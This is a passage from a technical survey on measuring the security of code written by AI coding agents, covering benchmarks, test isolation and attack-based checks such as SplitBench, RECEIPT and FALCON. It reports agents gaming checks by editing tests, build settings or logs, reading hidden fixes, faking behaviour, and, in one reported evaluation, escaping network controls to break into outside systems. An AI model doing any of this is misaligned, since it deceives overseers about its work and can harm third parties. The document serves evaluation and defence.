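| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Choose the likely weakness types first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
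| The prompt names the tested weakness type | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Similar advice helped much more on the function-level benchmark CWEval, perhaps partly because its tasks are smaller. A typical SusVibes solution changes 175 lines in a project of 236,000, so an agent can know the type of weakness without knowing where in the code it could arise. But the experiments also used different models, and Zhao and colleagues tried the advice on only one.

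SusVibes scores are also upper bounds. Tasks have an average of 3.5 security tests, compared with 67 functional tests, and each task's security tests check only for a flaw that human developers once made.

### Newer models in the Agent Security League

Most of the models in the SusVibes study date from 2025. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for agent-written code, runs newer models on SusVibes tasks and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. It has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code, but the tasks and hidden tests come from an academic benchmark.

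The two task sets differ. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes the original 200 tasks, from before Zhao and colleagues' final review. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the League excludes tasks whose security tests demand details that an agent could hardly guess. The published scores imply that 179 tasks remain, since *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports 156 working solutions for a score of 87.2%.

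The League also counts a solution as a failure if the agent copied the original fix or reproduced it from its training data. The scores below come from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and, for the newest model, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

| Model and agent | Working | Correct and secure | Solutions disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 63 |
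| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 1 |

*Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the best security score has more than doubled from 17.3% since the League started in April 2026. But more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still failed the security tests.

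The ranking depends on the disqualifications. If remembered fixes counted, Opus 5 would score 46.4% and Fable 5.1 only 41.3%. Fable 5.2's low share of working solutions is also a poor measure of its ability, because the League disqualified so many of them. But a remembered fix is weak evidence that a model would write secure code for a new feature, so the stricter scores are more useful for predicting that. Scores also vary with the agent. Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code, while *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29% in Cursor.

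### Whether a model can write the missing policy

A language model can fill in a table of roles and actions within seconds, but the result depends on what the model has read. If it reads the thumbnail service's code, which checks for a login but not for ownership, it may conclude that every logged-in user is allowed to view every picture. Tests based on that rule would pass on the flawed code. They would fail after someone adds the owner check, because the service would then refuse requests that the tests require it to allow.

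A model given only a product description, where the pictures are labeled private, is more likely to write the right rule. But it may invent rules for matters the description doesn't cover, such as whether administrators can view private pictures.

*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) guards against both mistakes by requiring every test to rest on the written contract. The benchmark has 56 web services, each with an OpenAPI description and a specification in ordinary language covering matters such as roles and ownership. One agent wrote the basic tests from these documents before a reference service existed, so it could not copy the behaviour of any code. A second agent rejected tests that the documents did not support. For example, a service might answer a request to delete a nonexistent item with status 404, or with 204 because the item is absent either way. If the contract doesn't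 specify which status to return, no test may require one over the other.

The researchers then looked for requirements that the basic tests had missed. An agent proposed further tests and ran them on the reference service. When the service failed a test, a reviewing agent checked whether the contract supported it. If so, the test was added to the benchmark and a coding agent repaired the service. This process added 640 tests to the original 7,250.

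| Model | Services that pass the basic tests | Services that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.9% |

Many of the failures involved access between users, inconsistent data or multi-step processes. The drop is steep partly because one failed test fails the whole service, and because the researchers chose the extra tests to target mistakes that their own reference service had made. The scores measure correctness in general, not only security. The reviewer is also a language model, so it may misread the contract in the same way as the agent that wrote the test.

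BackendForge supports the more optimistic view that many flaws causing no crash are hard to test only because nobody has written down the rule. Compagna describes a SusVibes task based on an old flaw in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Anyone on the network could read its error log because the code served the log through a route that bypassed the login check. Once somebody has written the rule "only logged-in users may read the error log", a test can send one request without a login and check that the program refuses it.

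Writing such rules is manageable. BackendForge's services have 42 operations on average, so a table of operations and five roles would have 210 cells. A model could draft the table from the requirements and mark any cells the requirements don't settle for a person to decide.

A written rule helps less against the predictable login tokens. The requirement "nobody can work out another user's token" is clear, but a test can cover only the guessing methods its author has thought of.

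## Parts of the test set-up that the agent can affect

A coding agent usually works in a repository that contains the program along with its build script, fuzzing harnesses, seeds and tests. The agent can change a security check's verdict by editing these supporting files, without making the program safer. It may do this by accident, such as when tidying an old build script, or on purpose, because it was told to make the check pass. The result often looks the same either way, so whoever sets up the check should settle the important choices in advance and prevent the agent from changing them.

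### Choices that decide the verdict

Fuzzing tests only the functions that a harness calls. Suppose an agent adds animated pictures to the thumbnail decoder, in a new function called `decode_frames`. The old harness calls only `decode`, so it passes even if `decode_frames` has serious bugs. An agent that writes its own harness may also leave out the riskiest function, perhaps because the others were easier to set up. Before the work starts, the evaluator should list the functions that will receive outside data and require a harness for each.

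Sanitizers depend on compiler options, which are set in files that agents routinely edit. An agent might switch the thumbnail service to a packaging tool that compiles the C decoder with its own default options, which would remove ASan without an error message. Source code can also contain annotations that exempt a function from a sanitizer. Developers occasionally need these for unusual but correct code. The evaluator should keep the build command outside the repository, confirm that the compiled program contains the sanitizer, and have a person approve any new exemption.

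Rebuilding the program from scratch does not help if the agent's files can change the settings. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. The agent submitted an invalid proof together with a setting that turned off part of the proof checking. The grader rebuilt everything in an isolated environment, but it also applied the agent's setting and gave full marks.

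Poorer seeds or a shorter session make the fuzzer less likely to find a flaw. Agent code that slows down each run has the same effect, even if nobody has changed the settings, so the evaluator should set a minimum number of runs as well as a time limit. The evaluator should also replace old seeds if the agent changes the file format, since the new decoder may reject them all at the first byte.

Tests often replace a database or a login system with a simple stand-in. If the stand-in treats every visitor as the same user, the two-account test reports a leak even in a service that checks ownership. If a stand-in for the picture store checks ownership, the test passes even if the real service does not. In the Autoware experiment, where models replaced missing components with stubs, fuzzing confirmed none of the 740 suspected weaknesses. Haque and colleagues attribute this to failed builds, not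 to safe code. An evaluator should list the components that a test may replace and treat a run that replaces any others as inconclusive.

Error handling can hide a crash. Web servers commonly restart a worker process that has died, so a client may see only one failed request, and an exploit script that checks later replies would record a pass. Restarting the worker is good practice in production, and so is catching the exception caused by a corrupt image. But if a handler catches every exception, a fuzzer that checks for uncaught exceptions will find none. The evaluator should record process exits and sanitizer reports outside the service, and count them even if the service recovers.

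Finally, many harnesses search a log for certain words to decide whether the code passed. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, point out that the harness of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, reads its verdict from a test log to which the agent's code can also write. The harness catches forged lines only if the test command also exits with an error. Ordinary failures can also produce false passes. On one task in another benchmark, DeepSWE, the tests crashed in five of the compared runs, and the original grader counted all five as passes. A safer script checks the results against the number of tests that should run and requires a result from each.

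### Inserting a known flaw

A fuzzing set-up that has stopped working reports no crashes, just like one that is testing secure code. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can add a flaw on purpose and see whether it raises an alarm. In a repaired version of the thumbnail decoder, two extra lines after the memory allocation are enough:

```c
if (width == 3 && height == 5)
    pixels[size] = 0;        /* inserted flaw: one byte too far */
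```

A picture of 3 × 5 pixels needs 60 bytes. The standard allocator on 64-bit Linux provides 72, so the extra write does no damage in an ordinary build, but ASan reports it. The evaluator first replays a 3 × 5 picture. If the final verdict is "fail", the harness reaches the decoder, ASan is active and the script reads the results correctly. The evaluator then removes that picture from the seeds and lets the fuzzer search for one. If the fuzzer finds one within the time limit, the session is long enough for a flaw this easy to trigger, though perhaps not for a harder one.

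The planted flaw belongs in a copy of the agent's finished version, because the agent may have changed the build along with the code. Each kind of check also needs its own flaw. For MSan, the copy could leave one pixel unwritten, and for the two-account test it could omit the owner check.

The AI company Reflection applied a similar control to tasks for training its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a script with the reference solution had to get full marks on all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to get zero on all five. Repeating the test exposes graders that give random results, but five attempts reliably catch only the worst. A grader that wrongly rejects the reference solution one time in ten would still accept it five times in a row 59% of the time.

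Catching an inserted flaw shows that the check works at one place in the program. Coverage of the changed lines shows whether the runs reached the rest of the agent's work. Suppose an agent changes 40 lines and the runs execute 36 of them, or 90%. If the other four lines handle files that end early, the runs have not tested whether the decoder still leaks leftover memory. A minimum coverage percentage is useful for stopping bad runs automatically, but somebody should also read the list of lines that never ran.

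These controls lead to a rule for the verdict. The first row that matches applies:

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An attack worked or a sanitizer reported an error in the agent's code | Fail |
| The old version of the program does not build or run either | Inconclusive; repair the set-up |
| Only the new version does not build or run | Reject the change, with no verdict on its security |
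| The inserted flaw raised no alarm | Inconclusive |
| There were too few runs, or important changed lines never ran | Inconclusive |
| None of these | Pass |

Also running the old version helps distinguish a broken test machine from a broken change. Houlamy and colleagues use a stricter rule. If the test environment crashes or runs out of time, the agent's solution fails, because the agent's code could have caused the crash or timeout. An attempt gets no verdict only if the surrounding infrastructure fails, and it never counts as a pass. The agent therefore gains nothing by breaking the test, but an unreliable test will fail some good solutions.

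### Separate environments for the work and the verdict

Making the test files read-only is an obvious safeguard, but the agent's code may still share a machine with the tests, along with the libraries and tools that they use. Houlamy and colleagues' system, SplitBench, separates the two:

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench collects the files it changed within certain folders, leaving out the tests.
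2. SplitBench copies these files into a fresh copy of the original project, which has no network access.
3. A small program there runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs.
4. A separate program outside compares the outputs with the expected answers.

In one task, the agent has to extend a programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives every second letter. The test environment receives the expression but not the expected answer, `ace`. Even if the agent's code took over that environment, it would still have to return `ace` to pass. A forged message that all tests had passed would have no effect.

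*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) warns that if the list of files to collect is too broad, altered inputs or program libraries can get into the test environment along with the solution.

Zheng and colleagues examined 419 recorded episodes of cheating or attempted cheating, from 178 benchmark tasks, and estimated which ones each safeguard would have made impossible by itself.

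| Safeguard | Share of affected tasks protected |
|---|---|
| Separate test environment | 82–95% in each of four classes, including reading hidden answers and changing trusted files |
| Agent runs without administrator rights | About half, for reading hidden answers and changing trusted files |
| Read-only task files | About a third, for changing trusted files |
| No network access | 2% |

Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, so the estimates don't account for agents that would have found another route. None of the safeguards helped with tests that accept bad solutions or with graders that treat an error as a pass.

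The figure for network access is low because most of the cheating in these tasks was local. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI got past the network controls through a package server they were allowed to use. They then broke into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for material about their tasks.

Security checks are harder to protect than most functional tests, because the right result is often that nothing happens. Code that controls the test environment can report that no crash occurred without knowing a secret answer. Houlamy and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they told an agent to cheat on a task that involved making a library reject header values containing line breaks. The agent left the library unchanged and had its code send the test program the expected rejections, which passed SplitBench's check. The evaluator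 therefore needs evidence from outside the tested process, such as an exit code recorded by the container system or a planted file that the attack should not be able to change. The two-account test is easier to protect, because it can send its requests from another machine.

### False successes in cross-site scripting tests

An agent that looks for flaws has the opposite incentive, since it succeeds when the check raises an alarm. Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RECEIPT* with cross-site scripting, an attack in which one user gets a website to run a script in another user's browser. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find such flaws in web applications and gave it the source code, a running copy of each application and access to the server.

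A natural oracle is a browser that reports whether the script ran. But the agent found three ways to trigger it without a real attack:

- It changed the database or the source code directly, which a remote attacker could not do.
- It put the script into the test browser itself, bypassing the application.
- It used the wrong roles, for instance by logging in as an administrator who is allowed to publish scripts.

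RECEIPT, the researchers' system, accepts an attack only if it works again under stricter conditions. It starts a fresh copy of the application and runs the attacker's script in a separate container that can only send web requests. The victim's part of the test may include only ordinary actions, such as clicking and typing. Accounts with a higher role than the attacker's get new passwords, so any credentials the agent saw for them earlier no longer work. The script must also deliver a random token, valid for one test, to a function in the victim's browser.

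The researchers added these conditions one at a time on 27 applications:

| Check | Attacks reported | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own attacks | 11 | 5 |
| A browser reports whether the script ran | 111 | 10 |
| + fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 |
| + limits on what attacker and victim can do | 32 | 14 |
| + separate roles | 14 | 14 |

The browser check is more objective than the agent's own judgment, but a larger share of its alarms were false (91% compared with 55%). Agents found more real attacks as the check became stricter, partly because an agent that accepts its own weak evidence stops searching too early. In a larger test on the latest versions of 50 applications, RECEIPT confirmed 30 flaws, 24 of them previously unknown, with no false alarms.

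The result depends on the evaluator assigning the roles correctly. If the "attacker" is someone the application trusts to publish scripts, RECEIPT will confirm attacks that do not exploit a flaw. The strict conditions prevent false alarms, but the agent can still miss flaws. Given 45 older versions with a known flaw, it found that flaw in 16.

### How often agents pass without earning it

Code may pass a check undeservedly because the agent cheated, the tests are too weak, or the test set-up is broken, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Most measurements of agents' behaviour come from ordinary programming benchmarks, so they show what agents do under pressure to pass but not how often agents interfere with security checks.

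*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports an automated review of the model Qwen-Turbo's attempts to solve repository tasks. Of these attempts, 59.99% passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test configuration or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
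| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Attempts that changed the tests or their configuration passed less often than average. Cheating may have been less effective because the Qwen team had already closed some known loopholes, and agents may also cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve. Not every flagged attempt is dishonest. In one published example, an agent added its own test file to reproduce a bug.

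The team then trained the model with a monitor that penalized suspicious behaviour. The share of attempts that passed with such behaviour fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average across three benchmarks, while the share that passed without it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, the team used the same kind of monitor for both training and scoring, so cheating that it fails to recognize would not show up in these figures.

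Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not really solve the task, and a "violation" only if there is also evidence that it cheated knowingly in a way that affected the grade. In one pass that was unearned but not a violation, the agent wrote the seven tests it had been asked for but put them in the wrong file, and the grader accepted them.

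The rates below are for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks. A task counts toward a rate if at least one of the model's passing attempts was a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

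In most violations, the agent read the official fix in the repository's history. Violations dropped sharply in the newest models, but access to the history and the internet differed between test runs, so better behaviour may not fully explain the drop. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the highest violation rate was only 13%.

Closing such a loophole can be as difficult as repairing a vulnerability. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the agent's recorded route to the hidden material, and replaying it no longer worked. But another copy of a hidden test was still on the machine, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The replay had missed this gap, as replaying a single PoC can miss flaws in a patch fitted to it.

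Once the evaluator has separated the environments, weak tests become the main problem. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 tasks to SplitBench and told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass them without solving them. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 succeeded:

| Reason for the undeserved pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 47 |
| The answers were already public | 12 |
| The agent's code faked the required behaviour | 3 |
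| The researchers had made a mistake in converting the task | 2 |
| A flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

In one of the weak tests, agents had to report the number of tokens in a dataset, but the grader checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. An agent passed by writing down every number below ten million. Isolation would not have prevented this, because the grader worked as programmed.

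Broken tests can also lead agents to cheat. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems whose tests rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. The models cheated in 23.6% of attempts, by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. They almost never cheated on nine problems with working tests.

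Gomez then added a written rule against cheating and a tool for reporting defects. The rule alone reduced cheating to 9.7%, the tool alone to 15.0%, and both together to 5.3%. The share of problems solved hardly changed. These rates are not typical of all models, because Gomez selected models that cheated in at least 8% of attempts. But a reporting tool takes little effort to add, and the evaluator can use its reports to find tests that need repair.

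### A visible copy and a protected copy

Hiding the whole check from the agent would make tampering harder, but it would also hide useful information. A sanitizer report with the line number of an out-of-bounds write is much more helpful to the agent than a bare rejection. The sensible compromise is to give the agent a copy of the check to use during development and run a protected copy to decide whether the code passes.

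In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an agent improves another AI system and can submit it repeatedly to a separate grading service, which returns a score and a record of each practice task. At the end, the agent chooses one version, and the service tests it once on different tasks without giving feedback.

For the thumbnail service, the visible copy could contain the real build command, the sanitizers, the harness, some seeds and a few exploits. The protected copy would use the same build and rules but different seeds, new random secrets and additional exploits. The rules don't need to be secret, and keeping them secret rarely works for long. SplitBench, for example, assumes that the agent may know all the grading code and hides only the test data and the seed for its random numbers.

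Sometimes the agent's code will pass the visible copy of the check but fail the protected copy. To find out why, the evaluator can run the visible inputs in the protected environment. If the code fails on them there, the two environments probably differ, perhaps because a library is missing. If it passes, it probably has a flaw that the visible inputs do not trigger.

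## What happens when code is revised until the check passes

An agent with its own copy of a check can revise its code until the code passes. Suppose the visible exploits for the thumbnail service upload files named `../target` and `../../target`, and the agent responds with this repair:

```python
name = upload.filename.replace("../", "")
upload.save(os.path.join(UPLOAD_DIR, name))
```

Both exploits now fail. But removing `../` from `....//target` leaves `../target`, so that name still escapes the upload folder. The name `/data/target` escapes too, because `os.path.join` ignores the upload folder when the second part is an absolute path. The agent may have acted in good faith, since nothing it saw showed that the repair was incomplete.

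Revising code until it passes a check can make a pass weaker evidence of security. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are secure, and a check rejects only 20 of the 40 insecure ones. Of the 80 programs that pass, 75% are secure. An agent then revises the 20 rejected programs until they pass, but it removes the flaw in only 10 and hides it from the check in the other 10. Now all 100 programs pass, and 70% of them are secure. The pass rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but the share of all programs that are secure has risen by only 10.

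To measure real progress, an evaluator therefore needs held-out tests, which neither the agent nor its feedback has used. These tests must also check that the code works. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe early experiments in which a model rewarded only for code without detected flaws learned to write empty programs and comments.

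### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 31 small Python tasks. They split each task's tests into visible and hidden ones by type of behaviour or attack, so a hidden test might use a different encoding or delimiter from the visible ones. Five models wrote a total of 465 programs, then made up to two revisions to each program that failed visible tests.

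| Version | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| After revision | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

The feedback turned 80 programs that had failed hidden tests into programs that passed them all, and it never made a program that had passed all the hidden tests fail one. But the share of misleading passes more than doubled, much as in the example of the 100 programs.

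Feedback also can't help when the code already passes every visible test. In one part of the experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the visible tests before writing its code and passed them all in each of its 55 attempts. It therefore never revised anything, although 18.2% of its programs failed hidden tests. More rounds of revision would not have helped, but more varied attacks might have.

### Making a static warning disappear

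Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, show how easily a flaw can escape a static tool. A web service should redirect users only to pages on `example.com`. Here are two faulty ways to check the host name:

```python
if ".example.com" in host:     # CodeQL reports this

DOMAIN = "example.com"
if DOMAIN in host:             # CodeQL misses this
```

Both accept `a.example.com.attack.com`, which belongs to the attacker. An agent could remove the warning by giving the text a name, which many programmers would consider good style.

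Peng and colleagues also give a correct CodeQL warning as an example of a false alarm. The flagged code keeps the last two parts of the host name and checks that they end in `example.com`, so it accepts `attack-example.com`.

CWEval, their benchmark, avoids such disputes by running the code and checking where the redirect leads. Each of its 119 tasks comes with a secure solution that must pass every test and an insecure one that must pass only the functional tests. The tasks cover 31 weakness types in five languages.

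Pourleyli and colleagues studied 1,355 Python files, of which 654 passed two static tools, Bandit and Semgrep. They confirmed a working attack on 83 of those 654 files (12.7%). More of them may be exploitable, because the study's agent attacked only files in which a model had suspected a weakness.

But this share can't be applied to ordinary agent code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, a set of hand-written programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. Many of the confirmed weaknesses, such as predictable random numbers, were also relatively easy to demonstrate. However, nobody had revised these files to satisfy the static tools, so the share could be higher in code that an agent has edited until the warnings stopped.

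### How FALCON attacks and judges code

FALCON, the system that Le and colleagues built, bases its feedback on what the program does under attack:

1. It lists the functions, methods and classes that the agent changed, leaving out tests.
2. A language model writes 5 to 10 attack scripts for each of them. A script sets up the attack and supplies the input, but doesn't state an expected result.
3. Nine rules reject scripts that could fake a violation, for instance by redefining the function under attack.
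4. FALCON runs the remaining scripts in a container. Three more rules discard runs in which the target never ran or did not cause the reported effect.
5. A crash from a memory error or a sanitizer report counts as a violation. Otherwise, 21 detectors look for signs of particular weaknesses in the record of the run.
6. If the result is still unclear, a language model judges the record without seeing the code.

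FALCON discarded 11.39% of scripts on SusVibes, most of which had passed the first nine rules and failed only when they ran. If it discards every script, FALCON reports "no evidence" instead of "secure".

For the thumbnail service, a script could place a marked file above the upload folder and pass `../target` to the upload function. The path traversal detector is triggered if the service reads or overwrites the marked file. The detector for missing authorization works only if the task description states which users may not see an item.

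The scripts leave out expected results because language models often get them wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to catch faulty patches also failed on the correct patch. An agent that revises its code to pass such a test may break something that worked.

### Four kinds of feedback over five rounds

Le and colleagues used CWEval to compare FALCON with three other kinds of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the programs and revised them over five rounds, while CWEval's own tests stayed hidden.

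| Feedback | Change in share rated secure by the feedback | Change in held-out correct-and-secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points (30 more tasks) |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points (8 more tasks) |
| A model judging the source code | +16.0 points | None |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points (2 fewer tasks) |

All four reported progress. A developer who saw only those reports would have ranked the source-code judge second, but its net gain was zero, because it gained six Python tasks and lost four in C++ and two in Go.

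With FALCON, the held-out rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The first revision alone accounted for 24 of the 30 additional tasks.

Each method was run only once, so the loss of two tasks could be chance, but a gain of 30 is too large to be chance. The two columns measure slightly different things, since the held-out rate requires code that works as well as being secure. FALCON also gives the agent an attack script and a record of the attack's effects, so part of its advantage may come from better explanations, not only better verdicts.

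### How accurate the verdicts are

Le and colleagues' comparison of oracles on inputs with known verdicts also included model judges and CodeQL.

| Judge | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases flagged | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash oracle | 68.3% | 2.2% | $0 |
| Crash oracle and 21 detectors | 97.4% | 2.3% | $0 |
| The same, with GPT-5.2 judging unclear runs | 99.8% | 2.7% | $0.085 |
| GPT-5.2 judging every run | 99.8% | 23.9% | $0.634 |
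| GPT-5.2 judging the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | $1.227 |
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% | $0 |

The paper describes the costs as per example, but they match the token counts only if each figure is roughly the total for all 119 tasks. Judging source code with GPT-5.2 would then cost about one cent per program. These figures exclude the cost of writing and running the attacks.

The source-code judge wrongly flagged half of the secure cases. In a repair loop, such false alarms often prompt the agent to change code that was fine, which may explain the lost C++ and Go tasks.

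Even a false alarm rate of 2.3% can add up, because FALCON runs several scripts against each function. If false alarms were independent, ten scripts would raise at least one against a secure function 21% of the time. False alarms probably cluster on the same programs, so the true figure should be lower.

### Smaller gains in whole repositories

Le and colleagues repeated the repair experiment with three sizes of GPT-5.4 on CWEval and SecCodeBench-V2. Chen and colleagues built SecCodeBench-V2 from 98 past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal code, and in each task a model writes or repairs one function inside a complete project. FALCON raised the correct-and-secure rate by 24.4 to 25.2 points on CWEval and by 22.5 to 24.0 points on SecCodeBench-V2.

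The gains on SecCodeBench-V2 varied by language. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 58% to 96% in Python but only from 13% to 31% in Go. For flaws that are hard to test for, such as weak cryptography, the benchmark uses a vote among several models, so its held-out scores depend partly on the kind of judgement that did poorly on CWEval.

One of the Go tasks shows why a benchmark needs varied attacks. The function runs the system's `ping` command with a host name from the user:

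```go
exec.Command("bash", "-c", fmt.Sprintf("ping -c '%d' '%s'", count, host))
```

The security tests hide a second command in the host name, using a semicolon, a pipe, backticks and other tricks. Most of these do nothing here, because the shell treats everything inside single quotes as plain text. An attack has to close the quote first, and if no test did that, this vulnerable function would pass.

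FALCON's gains were much smaller on SusVibes, where agents edit whole repositories. The table gives the average over three agents: SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code.

| Model | Passed the security tests | With FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.8% | 24.9% |

The share of working solutions also rose slightly, so the agents didn't gain security by removing features. But about three quarters or more of the tasks still failed, probably partly because the changes are much larger than in CWEval, where a reference solution changes only 10 lines on average. FALCON also attacks one function, method or class at a time, while many SusVibes flaws involve rules that apply across a project, such as who may read a log.

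### Using the verdict as a training reward

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of reinforcement learning for programming. They note that running code often gives little or no signal about its security, so researchers working on vulnerabilities mostly reward models for matching labels or known fixes.

Le and colleagues tested FALCON as a reward for training two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Half of the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the other half was a security score from FALCON, Yao and colleagues' static analyser or the learned scorer in *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026). Every reward rose during training. On 164 held-out tasks, the larger model reached a correct-and-secure rate of 68.7% with FALCON, 57.1% with the static analyser and 54.5% with the learned scorer. For the smaller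 model, the static and learned rewards kept rising while the held-out rate eventually fell. Averaging these two rewards did not solve the problem, perhaps because the learned scorer's training labels come partly from static analysers, so both may miss the same flaws. Averaging FALCON with the learned scorer gave the best result, 77.3% for the larger model.

In training, FALCON left out the model judge and did not penalize inconclusive runs, to avoid teaching the model over-cautious habits such as rejecting every file name that contains a dot. As a result, a program that no script managed to attack gets the same security reward as one that withstood ten attacks, so a model could learn to write code that the scripts can't reach. This risk is higher because, to save time, Le and colleagues had another model write the scripts for each task before training and reused them throughout. With 50 passes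 through the tasks and 8 attempts per pass, the model could try about 400 programs per task against the same scripts.

The held-out gains show that the model learned more than how to avoid these scripts, but it may also have learned some avoidance. An evaluator can watch for this by tracking the share of inconclusive runs during training. If the share rises, the reward is becoming less informative. In the extreme case, every program gets the same security score, as happened in a small trial described in *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026). The security score came from Bandit, which flagged none of the 80 programs in the final evaluation. Only one of these programs passed any functional tests.

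### How far to trust a clean verdict from FALCON

How much a clean verdict from FALCON means depends on the number of attack scripts and which model wrote them. Le and colleagues had several models attack the same programs, which GPT-5.4 had written, and counted the tasks on which at least one attack succeeded according to FALCON's own verdict.

| Scripts requested per task | GPT-OSS-20B as attacker | GPT-5.4 as attacker |
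|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 20.2% |
| 2–5 | 14.3% | 26.9% |
| 5–10 | 16.8% | 36.1% |
| 10–20 | 16.8% | 40.3% |

With 5 to 10 scripts, the weaker attacker would have judged 23 more programs secure than the stronger one. GPT-5.4 was still finding more insecure programs at the largest budget, so even some of the programs it judged secure are probably insecure. Telling it which weakness was being tested did not help, and telling it the wrong one reduced its success rate from 26.9% to 16.8%.

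The detectors also have gaps. Le and colleagues wrote them by hand from the CWE catalogue's descriptions, without tuning them on the benchmarks. They cover 33 of the catalogue's entries. For any other weakness that doesn't cause a crash, FALCON relies on the model judge, which wasn't used during training.

In the repair experiments, the same model wrote the code, attacked it and judged the unclear runs. If the model fails to account for `os.path.join` ignoring the upload folder when a file name starts with a slash, it may write a faulty repair and then not try the attack that would expose it. A different model, ideally a stronger one, would be a better choice for the final attack.

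FALCON also writes new scripts in each round, so a flaw that an earlier script exposed could return unnoticed in a later revision. Replaying every successful script against later versions, as P2Patch does, would catch this with little extra work.
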